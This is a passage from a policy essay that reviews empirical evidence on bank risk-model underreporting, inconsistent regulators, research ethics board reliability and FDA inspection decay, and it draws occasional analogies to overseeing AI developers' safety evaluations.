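A bank that lowers its estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent frees €1.8 million, even though the loan is as risky as before. Regulators accepted this reliance on banks' own estimates because the standard approach treats sound and shaky companies alike, which rewards banks for lending to shaky ones at higher interest rates.

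### The same borrower, two estimates

German supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. They gave approval for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under each approach. The bank estimated the chance of default for both sets of loans, but the estimate affected required capital only for those under the internal approach.

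Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared different banks' estimates of the chance that a firm borrowing from them would default. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on it.

The low estimates were also wrong. For loans under the internal approach, banks estimated an average chance of default of 1.8 percent, but 2.1 to 3.0 percent defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still awaiting approval for that approach, the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for the loans under the internal approach would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher.

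The financial crisis might have surprised the banks, but it would have affected both groups of loans. Banks charged more interest on average for the loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underestimates were also worse at banks that were short of capital.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates had larger errors for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. They found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the internal approach, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. Models that had predicted defaults reasonably well became less reliable once banks gained from low estimates, and approval and yearly validation did not prevent this.

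American evidence supports the same conclusion. Several banks often share one large loan, called a *syndicated loan*, and each must estimate the loan's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. In their 2014 draft, which covers 15 banks, low-capital banks' estimates of the chance of default were as much as one percentage point below those of high-capital banks. A gap that large could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

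Individual banks' estimates also tended to be lower when their capital was lower, so the pattern seems to reflect more than some banks being more optimistic than others. It was strongest for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on the loans, so they contained less of what the lenders apparently knew. Plosser and Santos note that regulators set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly.

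Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their risk estimates for the same loans differed widely, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. Much of the variation is probably honest disagreement about uncertain borrowers, which makes a biased bank harder to detect.

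### Trading losses that exceed the forecast

Loans can take years to go bad, whereas a bank's trading desk learns its gain or loss every day. Banks estimate trading risk as *value at risk*, the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply this estimate by three to set the required capital, and they count the days when losses exceed the estimate. The multiplier starts to rise at five such days in a year and reaches four at ten.

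Suppose a bank's honest estimate is €100 million, which requires €300 million of capital. If it reports €80 million instead, it needs only €240 million. If it later suffers ten breaches, its multiplier rises from three to four and the requirement rises to €320 million. A bank in trouble may well risk needing €20 million more than the honest requirement later, when raising money may be easier, to save €60 million of capital now.

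*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this on some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. An accurate estimate should produce 0.63 breaches a quarter however much risk a bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a larger estimate. The banks averaged 0.54. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

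Bad models could explain some of this, especially in 2007 to 2009, when breaches rose at many banks. Comparing banks on either side of a penalty threshold is a better test. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that has just passed five already faces much of that penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, and there is no obvious reason why their models would be that much worse.

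Begley and colleagues also found that the link between low capital and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. The estimates were therefore least reliable during the periods when regulators most needed them. A daily check and a set penalty did not prevent this, because banks benefited immediately, before the penalty applied.

An AI developer whose own test decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold has a similar incentive. Its result is harder to check than a bank's because there are no daily losses to compare with the forecast and, hopefully, no series of catastrophes. A state could instead compare several evaluators' separate assessments of the same model, as with the syndicated loans. It could then see whether the developer's estimate was always the lowest and whether the gap widened before an important release. The comparison would fail if all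 the evaluators used the same flawed test.

### Risk officers with and without power

Some internal enforcers do appear to restrain their employers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a six-part index of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Four parts concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

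Companies with a high index before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower *tail risk*, measured as the average fall in the share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days. Over the longer period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk the next, even when a company was compared with itself at other times.

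These are correlations, and a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they still consider the effect of risk management very hard to separate from that of risk appetite.

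The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided something closer to an experiment. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used these thresholds to compare companies that had to comply with those that did not. The published version reports no evidence that either the committee or the officer changed bank risk.

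This evidence matters more for mandated self-governance than the earlier correlation does, because it concerns enforcers that the law required. It fits Krawiec's warning about compliance for show. But the mandate may have changed little at the biggest banks, since by Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition every company in their sample already had a chief risk officer by 2008. The Act could more easily make banks create the post than make them give the officer the pay and standing that the index also measured.

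Lower risk may also be the wrong test of a risk committee. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) too found no average reduction in risk, but they argue that a committee can work well without making the bank safer. Shareholders want a bank to take risks that pay, and a good committee helps it do so knowingly. The public, which bears part of the cost of a failure, may want the bank to take less risk. An AI developer's board could likewise understand the danger of a release and still accept more risk than the public would want.

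### What is missing on compliance officers

None of these studies measured the compliance officers who decide whether to report a suspicious customer. A risk officer who stops a bad loan saves the bank money, so shareholders have some reason to support the decision. A compliance officer, by contrast, may have to report a profitable customer whose crimes cost the bank nothing unless the authorities find out. Evidence that strong risk officers help banks avoid losses may therefore not apply to compliance officers, whose conflict of interest is closer to that of an AI safety chief delaying a lucrative release.

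The results of anti-money-laundering programs are also harder to measure. A bad loan eventually defaults, but nobody knows how much laundered money passed through a bank unnoticed. A bank that files more suspicious activity reports may be more vigilant, have more criminal customers, or be reporting harmless customers to protect itself. The reports are confidential, and banks don't have to record why they closed a case.

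The law sets out what these officers must do, and investigations such as the one into TD Bank show how they can fail. Those investigations begin with a failure, so they cannot show how often officers succeed. A researcher with access to confidential files could estimate this by planting test cases or having a second team review a random sample of closed alerts. It is also unclear whether more pay, direct access to the board or protection from dismissal would make officers report more of what they find.

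### Lenient examiners and their next jobs

Government inspectors have weaknesses too, including inconsistency between agencies. In the United States, many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so both regularly grade the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures.

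The fixed schedule matters because banks and examiners did not choose each other for a given visit. Kandrac and Schlusche cite the study as evidence that banks put off corrections until the stricter examiner arrives. They also note that, in contrast to their own result on staffing, it found no link between the number of examiners and leniency. The two findings are compatible if a district needs a minimum number of supervisors, but beyond that their attitude matters more than their number.

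State examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, where a strict grade can reduce lending. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that these examiners were lenient to win jobs at banks. An official who is lenient with a bank to protect local borrowers may be acting in good faith, but the bank benefits just as it would from capture.

Governments can have the same motive on a national scale. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, studied a 2011 exercise in which European authorities required banks to show more capital. Banks met part of the requirement by changing the adjustments in the calculation, without adding equity or reducing risk. The practice varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks. A government that regards an AI developer as a national champion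 could be tempted to treat it with similar leniency.

Examiners do move to banks, so the worry about future jobs remains. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced such careers through published CVs and found that more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If officials earned bank jobs by being lenient, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. The finding fits a different explanation, that banks hire former officials for their knowledge of demanding rules.

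That is reassuring about the most common suspicion, but the data describe flows of workers rather than individual examiners' decisions, so some examiners could still have softened a report for a prospective employer. Officials who expect banks to pay for their expertise might also favour complicated rules. Keeping staff was the clearer problem. More regulators left during booms, when banks may be building up the risks that later cause losses, and regulators' stays grew shorter over time, especially among the better educated.

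### Fewer supervisors and narrower examinations since 2025

Planned staff cuts at the Federal Reserve Board bear directly on these findings. In October 2025 the Board told employees that it intended to shrink its supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. The cut applies to the Board's own staff in Washington, not to the larger number of examiners at the regional Reserve Banks. It is much milder than the loss of staff in Dallas, where almost every field supervisor left within months.

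In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to spend excessive time on processes, procedures and documentation. Effective January 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency dropped the fixed examination tasks that its own policies had required at community banks, though the examination cycle set by law remains.

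The value of a narrower focus depends on how examiners use the time it saves. The German evidence gives little reason to trust a model because it is well documented, and examiners who test loans instead of checking paperwork may find more problems. But weak procedures can be an early sign of trouble, before any loss appears in the accounts. Examiners who must wait until a risk is financially material may act later, and delay made failures more expensive in the thrift crisis.

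There is no good evidence yet on the effects. Researchers could learn little from a low number of bank failures in 2026, because the thrifts took on risk within months of losing their supervisors but many failed years later, and the benefits of closer supervision appear mainly in recessions. A fall in supervisory criticisms would be just as ambiguous.

In March 2026 the federal agencies also proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's summary published by Columbia Law School. Kandrac and Schlusche could isolate the effect of supervision because the thrifts in every district faced the same regulations. If American banks take more risk in the next few years, researchers will have to separate the effects of fewer supervisors, narrower examinations and different capital rules.

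## Tests and surveys of research ethics committees

An ethics committee's decisions are easier to test than those of a bank's compliance officer, whose files are confidential. An investigator can send the same protocol to a second committee, or submit a fictitious, dangerous protocol and see which committees approve it. Researchers and government auditors have done both on a small scale.

### The same protocol before two committees

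American institutions that experiment on animals with federal money must have an animal care and use committee, which approves protocols much as an IRB approves research on people. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, had a second committee review each of 150 protocols that 50 of these committees had already reviewed. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

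Raw agreement rates can mislead here. If two committees each approve 98 percent of protocols and choose the rest at random, they will agree 96 percent of the time. If one approves 98 percent and the other 50 percent, chance alone produces 50 percent agreement. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called *kappa*:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

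Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two committees that each approve 98 percent of protocols and agree on 97 percent of them have a kappa of only 0.23. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* quotes a passage reporting that the committees Plous and Herzog studied agreed no more often than expected by chance, even on experiments that caused pain or killed the animals.

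The committees also rated their own institutions' protocols much more favourably than outside reviewers did, and had approved 98 percent of them, according to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*. This could be favouritism toward colleagues, or the home committees may have understood the protocols better. Reviewers could make little or no sense of about a third of the protocols, and a home committee can ask the applicant what a confusing passage means. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

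Hansen and colleagues also examined committee rosters at 21 leading research institutions. On average, 67 percent of members were animal researchers and 10 percent had no affiliation with the institution. Animal researchers chaired 93 percent of the committees. Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the figures come from documents the institutions filed with the government. The study did not test whether committees with more outsiders decide differently.

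Varga (2013) points out in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that individual reviewers disagreed about almost everything except how much pain the animals would feel, the one question for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier test, by Rebecca Dresser in 1989, in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. The committees broadly agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether the research justified using animals at all. Clear criteria seem to make internal enforcers more consistent. An AI safety framework that requires staff to judge whether a risk is "acceptable", without criteria for doing so, invites the same kind of disagreement.

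### One study, many boards

For research on people, comparisons of ethics committees usually come from real studies that needed approval at several sites. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports how 14 American boards handled the same quality-improvement study. Twelve gave it expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven required documented consent and three did not. Two boards picked at random would therefore agree on the type of review 74 percent of the time and on documented consent 64 percent of the time.

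Chance would produce about the same rates if every board, without reading the studies, gave expedited review to six in seven and required documented consent in 11 out of 14. This does not mean the boards were careless, because with only one protocol, nobody can tell whether they would have treated a riskier study differently. Plous and Herzog could test this because they used many protocols.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, which followed a study of brain injuries, found that procedures differed across Europe and attributed the differences mostly to national legislation.

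In England, the Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 research ethics committees, tests them by giving several committees the same project and comparing their minutes. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) propose scoring each exercise by dividing the number of leading themes by the number of all themes raised. If the committees raised 20 different themes and 8 were leading themes, the score would be 0.4. A regulator could test AI developers' safety teams in a similar way by giving each team the same invented test results and asking whether it would release the model.

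A low agreement score would not show which team was wrong. Two boards can read the same regulation differently and both comply with it. *IRB practices and policies regarding the secondary research use of biospecimens* reports that boards take differing approaches to research on stored tissue, and concludes that this is not inherently a problem. Boards can also agree and all be wrong, so measuring error requires a case with a known right answer.

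### A fake device and a fake board

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) describes how investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical device for women to aid healing after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators wrote a vague protocol, forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and approached three independent boards, which review studies for outside clients.

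| Board | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simpler language in the consent form | Approved the study unanimously; its minutes called the device "probably very safe" |
| 2 | The results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | Did not approve it; an employee later called the protocol "junk" |
| 3 | A surgical diagram, and details of timing and locations | Voted unanimously to reject it, according to a member |

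The investigators had falsely told Board 1 that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board could have checked the FDA's online database but did not, and it never saw the animal results. ProPublica later identified the board as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast's chief executive protested to Congress that nobody had proved the company had committed a crime, in testimony published in Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). The FDA then cited Coast for five serious violations, and the company soon announced it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

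This result can't be used to estimate how often boards fail, because the investigators chose boards with light initial paperwork, which may also have been less careful. Even if the three boards had been chosen at random, one failure would leave a true failure rate anywhere between 1 and 91 percent plausible. Two boards with the same business model as Coast caught what it missed, so being paid by applicants does not by itself make a board useless. None of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, which suggests that boards are better at judging a protocol than at detecting false claims about who wrote it.

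Federal officials did no better in the same investigation. GAO's investigators registered a fictitious review board with HHS, using a mailbox as its address. They then applied on behalf of their fictitious company for an *assurance*, the document that lets an institution seek federal money for research on people. HHS approved the application, which named the fake board as the company's reviewer. A real company also sent the fake board a protocol involving invasive surgery.

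Three employees at the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees boards, handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. HHS officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true and would not think more scrutiny worthwhile even with more staff. They expected a later application for funding to expose a fraud. But the approval had already given the fake company credibility with one of the boards that rejected its protocol.

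### Members with ties to industry

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Massachusetts surveyed 893 members of medical schools' research ethics committees at 100 institutions in 2005. Of the 574 who replied, 36 percent had had at least one financial relationship with a drug or device company in the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*.

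Eric Campbell, who led the study, and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 with nearly 500 members. The share with industry ties had not changed significantly, but members handled them better, as Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) reports:

| Members' answers | First survey | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment for attending meetings or conferences | 16% | 9% |
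| Received payment for serving on a company's speakers' bureau | 14% | 4% |
| Did not know whether their board had a policy on conflicts | 41% | 32% |
| Disclosed their conflicts to the board (members with conflicts) | 55% | 80% |
| Always left the room during discussion (members with conflicts) | 38% | 68% |

Federal rules forbid members to vote on a protocol in which they have a conflict of interest, but a quarter of the members with conflicts had still done so. The share was lower than in the first survey, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The true figure may be higher, since some members will not have admitted to breaking the rule.

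When asked how colleagues with industry ties had presented protocols, 8 percent of board members reported a bias toward industry and 14 percent reported a bias against it. One possible reason for the bias against industry is that a member who consults for one company may gain when the board delays a competitor. A financial tie can therefore make an enforcer too strict as well as too lenient. The surveys recorded members' impressions and conduct but did not test whether financial ties changed a board's decisions.

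Rules on personal finances also miss a conflict that concerns the whole institution. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members. Some conflicts were indirectly financial, because the money went to a member's colleagues or university. Members could also want to help or compete with an applicant, and they often decided for themselves whether to withdraw. An AI developer's safety staff have a similar conflict on every release, and they can't all withdraw from the decision.

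### Boards that study sponsors pay

Independent boards like Coast reviewed 25 percent of American research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), although the pandemic may have inflated the second figure by slowing work at universities. Independent boards make up only 2 percent of all boards. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44 percent of all the drug research that GAO counted.

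Clients like the speed of independent boards. Two of these boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside research institutions took about 18 weeks. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that independent boards might put speed or profit ahead of research subjects. But independent boards can also be faster because they pay their members and meet at least weekly, whereas university boards often rely on unpaid professors who meet less regularly.

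Independent boards try to keep business interests away from reviewers. Some forbid members to own shares in the company that runs the board and bar sales staff from meetings. These rules protect individual members from pressure, but the company still depends on sponsors who can take their next study elsewhere, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants that hired them. No federal rule requires company or university boards to manage this kind of conflict.

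FDA inspections slightly suggest that independent boards may be less compliant than others. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, 7 percent of inspections of independent boards ended in the agency's most serious grade, compared with 4 percent of all board inspections. This is poor evidence of a real difference, because the FDA does not choose which boards to inspect at random. Sending the same protocols, some with planted flaws, to independent boards and other boards would provide better evidence.

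### Few inspections and no measure of success

Federal regulators seldom inspect either kind of board. About 1,800 organisations run some 2,300 boards under federal oversight. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA carried out an average of 133 board inspections a year, enough to reach each organisation under its authority about once every eight years. OHRP averaged seven inspections a year. At that rate it would need more than 230 years to visit every organisation it oversees once.

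OHRP inspects boards more thoroughly than the FDA does. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet, while FDA inspectors read up to three protocols. In 52 percent of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the board had broken the rules. That figure isn't comparable to the FDA's 4 percent, which counts only the FDA's most serious grade, but it is a reason not to assume that uninspected boards comply.

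Penalties were rare. In those 12 years the FDA restricted eight boards, for example by stopping them from approving new studies, and OHRP restricted none. The agencies also relied partly on unreliable data to choose which boards to inspect. One organisation with eight boards reported the total number of protocols across all eight as the figure for each board.

Inspectors check whether a board follows its procedures. Neither agency has assessed how well boards protect people, although in 1998 HHS's inspector general recommended finding ways to measure this. GAO cites four reviews of the research that found no validated measure of it. One of them, Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of empirical studies of American boards, found many studies of how boards are organised and how much they vary, but few of whether they protect people. Protection is hard to measure because, when nobody is hurt in a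 study, the board may have made it safer, the investigator may have designed it well, or it may never have been dangerous.

Officials and boards disagree on what counts as a failure. In 2013 OHRP found that a board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reviewing a trial with premature babies, had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then suspended its compliance action while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and that guidance was still unfinished ten years later.

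Little had changed by the end of 2025. GAO's record of its recommendations shows that OHRP was still developing a way to choose boards by risk, and that staff cuts had slowed the work. The FDA had found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up under 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the current number. GAO closed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness after the agencies consulted experts, even though HHS adopted no new measure.

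Those experts could have tried planted protocols on a large scale. GAO had listed the method among the possibilities and had shown in its own undercover test that it works. A wider test could also include officials. No study has given the same protocols to IRBs and to state reviewers, so nobody knows whether direct state review would catch more dangerous studies or block fewer harmless ones.

### When boards become too strict

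Researchers more often complain that boards obstruct harmless work. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system does more harm than good. He writes that research seldom injures people and that lawsuits, funders and professional standards would deter much of the harm without a board. He also argues that boards delay and distort useful studies, follow vague rules and face little accountability for their mistakes.

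Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, would reform the boards rather than abolish them. *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) blames much of their caution on federal officials, who suspended research at several leading universities around the turn of the century. Universities learned that their laboratories could be closed over a missing document, but that nobody would punish them for a slow review. FDA inspections could reinforce that lesson, because GAO found that the agency's letters to boards most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures.

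A well-known dispute in which the state was stricter than the internal enforcer supports Whitney's account. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped intensive care units in Michigan adopt a short checklist of ordinary hygiene steps for inserting catheters, and infections fell sharply. The university's board had treated the project as exempt from full review. OHRP disagreed in 2007, and data collection stopped until the office relented early the next year.

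The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. Suppose an ethics board's review delays the trial of a treatment that would save 1,200 lives a year, and the treatment reaches patients two months later as a result. In those two months, 200 people die who would have lived. No investigator traces those deaths to the board, but one death in a study it approved may lead to an inquiry. A board that wants to avoid blame will therefore demand too much of researchers.

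There is more evidence of delay than of its consequences. A 2019 RAND study that GAO cites found that full-board approval took about 44 days at universities and 25 days at government boards. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimate that seeking approval from many boards delayed one national study by six to eight months. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports complaints that boards go beyond protecting subjects and that each new board makes up many of its own rules, because nobody compiles past decisions.

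Boards cause only part of this delay. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit the paperwork, and the boards then approved it in 14. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules slowed the investigators, so the review system may still be partly responsible. Universities also add their own reviews, and some boards spend time improving a study's design, which may benefit both science and participants.

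Defenders also point to the changes boards require. In Sweden, committees approved the great majority of animal experiments between 1989 and 2000 but required changes to 18 percent of applications, and most of these changes made the procedures less harmful, according to Varga. Review may also deter researchers from submitting bad proposals, though that effect leaves no record. Klitzman, in his book *The Ethics Police?* (2015), accepts many of the complaints but wants boards made more open and consistent rather than abolished. Defenders can add that Congress required boards in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated for decades. They can also note that the professional standards Schneider relies on had not stopped the study.

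Schneider and Whitney argue plausibly that boards gradually became stricter, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving a board the same protocol ten years apart. The government has also openly reduced some of the burden through the revised Common Rule, which exempts more kinds of low-risk research. The rule also lets several sites rely on one board, and now requires this for most federally funded studies at more than one American institution.

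A university loses little when its board delays a harmless study, but delay costs an AI developer money. The developer's safety staff are therefore more likely to become lax than to develop the caution that Schneider and Whitney describe. State inspectors of AI would be in a position closer to that of IRBs, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice that a useful model had arrived late.

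## What inspection records show over time in drug plants and factories

Nobody seems to have tracked one ethics board's standards over a decade, but the FDA has inspected many of the same drug plants repeatedly. Researchers can use its records to check whether standards slip over time, both in the plants and among the inspectors. Workers may grow careless between visits, and an investigator who keeps returning to the same plant may stop noticing problems.

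### How compliance decays between visits

Safe drug manufacture depends on workers following written routines, such as cleaning a machine in a set way or recording each weight as they take it. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used the results of successive FDA inspections to measure how closely plants around the world followed these routines. Plants tended to follow the routines less closely as time passed after an inspection, and the next inspection halted the decline. The pattern was widespread, though some plants declined much more than others.

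The statistical model uses the logarithm of the time since the last visit, as the paper's *Erratum* (2020) shows. Each doubling of the gap therefore has the same estimated effect, so a plant slips about as much between the first and second years as between the second and fourth. Each further improvement of the same size takes more visits. Cutting the gap from four years to two takes one extra visit every four years, while cutting it from two years to one takes two extra visits over the same period for roughly the same improvement.

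Anand blames complacency. He told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people who repeat a task do not automatically get better at it, and that a company has to make stability an explicit goal. Mergers appeared to speed up the decay, perhaps because staff were worrying about their jobs and arguing over whose procedures to keep. Acquisitions appeared to halt it, which Anand attributes to the buyer usually being the healthier company and bringing better quality control.

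The quality units that American rules require did not prevent the decay. They may have slowed it, but the study could not test this because it had no comparable plants without such units. The Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) found less decay at firms with several plants than at firms with one, and it recommends mock inspections involving senior managers. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reports that at the plants with the best records, senior managers enforced the routines even under cost or delivery pressure.

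A second set of FDA data gives weaker support for decay. In their draft paper *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003. Plants that had gone longer without an inspection were more likely to get the FDA's worst grade, Official Action Indicated. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between the plants that the FDA inspected most often. Some of the apparent decay may therefore come from differences between plants.

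A simple comparison could also make decay look smaller than it is. If the FDA returns sooner to plants it distrusts, the plants with long gaps between inspections will mostly be the good ones. To measure decay properly, researchers need gaps whose length doesn't depend on a plant's record.

During the pandemic, the FDA carried out no inspections in China or India between April 2020 and March 2021. In 2022 it was still inspecting 79 percent fewer foreign plants and 35 percent fewer domestic ones than in 2019, according to Axios' *Study finds sharp drop in FDA inspections since pandemic began* (2023). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the study, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, found that longer gaps between inspections were associated with lower adherence to the rules.

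The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA's Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality* reports that the share of inspections with the worst grade in 2021 was about double its earlier level. Some of that increase may be due to which plants the FDA chose to inspect, because an agency that can make only a few visits will start with the plants that worry it most. The data from the pause therefore support the idea that compliance declines without inspections, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how fast.

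The gaps between inspections remain long. The FDA conducted 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Even if it visited no plant twice, it reached little more than a quarter of the roughly 4,000 plants on its list. The FDA ranks plants by risk, so a plant with a good history may wait much longer than average for its next inspection. Its record will look good throughout that wait because no new findings are being added.

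### When the same investigator returns

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether investigators' ratings of medical device plants predicted later recalls. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. If investigators judge plants well, plants with bad ratings should go on to have more recalls.

The grade an investigator gave on a first visit to a plant predicted recalls well. Grades from the same investigator's later visits were much less informative, Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). The plant's risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the grade. The recall *hazard*, the rate at which recalls occur, was 57 percent higher after an investigator's third visit, according to Citeline's *BFFs With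 FDA?*.

This is the best available support for the prediction that a newcomer finds faults a familiar inspector has stopped recording. Newcomers also found many faults in the thrift crisis, but those newcomers numbered in the hundreds. Here, an unfamiliar inspector found more in a single visit than a familiar one did.

The 57 percent figure is less certain. The study's online appendix counts 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits by the same investigator, but only 285 third or later visits, about 6 percent of the total. One investigator went to the same plant 16 times. The FDA normally inspected device plants every two years, so a plant would ordinarily have had three or four inspections in the whole period, counting all investigators. Plants that one investigator visited many times were probably often in trouble, and such plants have more recalls. That does not so easily explain why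 the grades became less informative.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20 percent. This estimate is projected from past records, and actual rotation could do worse. An investigator who knows a plant may know where managers keep unfavorable records, which a replacement would have to learn.

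### Investigators who see different things

Rotation helps only if the next investigator is competent. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, found that FDA investigators differed considerably, depending partly on their training and experience. In an earlier draft of the paper, about 18 percent of the investigators singled out differed significantly from the average, after allowing for the type of plant and product. An inspection by one of this group raised the chance of the worst grade by 17 percentage points on average, and the strictest investigator raised it by 44.

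Recent practice mattered too. Investigators who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months were 20 points more likely to give the worst grade than those who had done five. Inspections from the year before that generally made no difference, which suggests that investigators forget.

Training investigators had mixed effects. A course on sterilisation raised the chance of the worst grade by about 26 percentage points, while a course on active ingredients lowered it by about 33. The second course may have reduced false alarms by teaching investigators which oddities are harmless, but it may also have made them too trusting. The grades alone are not enough to tell, because nobody knows which plants deserved them.

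Macher and colleagues doubt that capture explains most of the variation. They see no reason why more training or practice would lead to harsher grades if investigators were going easy on plants in the hope of industry jobs. This does not rule out capture in individual cases, but it suggests that differences in knowledge account for much of the apparent inconsistency.

When investigators are inconsistent, a manufacturer that changes its process, even for the better, risks an objection from the next investigator. If it leaves the process alone, it can say that the last investigator accepted it. Manufacturers and FDA investigators both described this problem to the researchers, who think it discourages firms from improving their methods.

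An inspectorate should therefore want its staff to have plenty of recent experience, spread over many sites. The FDA is struggling to maintain an experienced staff. GAO found that investigators had generally been leaving faster than the agency could hire, because of travel, pay, workload and poor training, and that many of those who remained were relatively inexperienced. In frontier AI, it would also be hard to spread experience over many sites, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect. An official could hardly gain experience without becoming familiar with the people at each one.

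### Surprise visits abroad

A company can also make an inspection less informative by preparing for it. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports that the FDA has given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO has pointed out that investigators abroad may have to rely on the plant for a translator. About 58 percent of the plants registered to make drugs for the American market are overseas.

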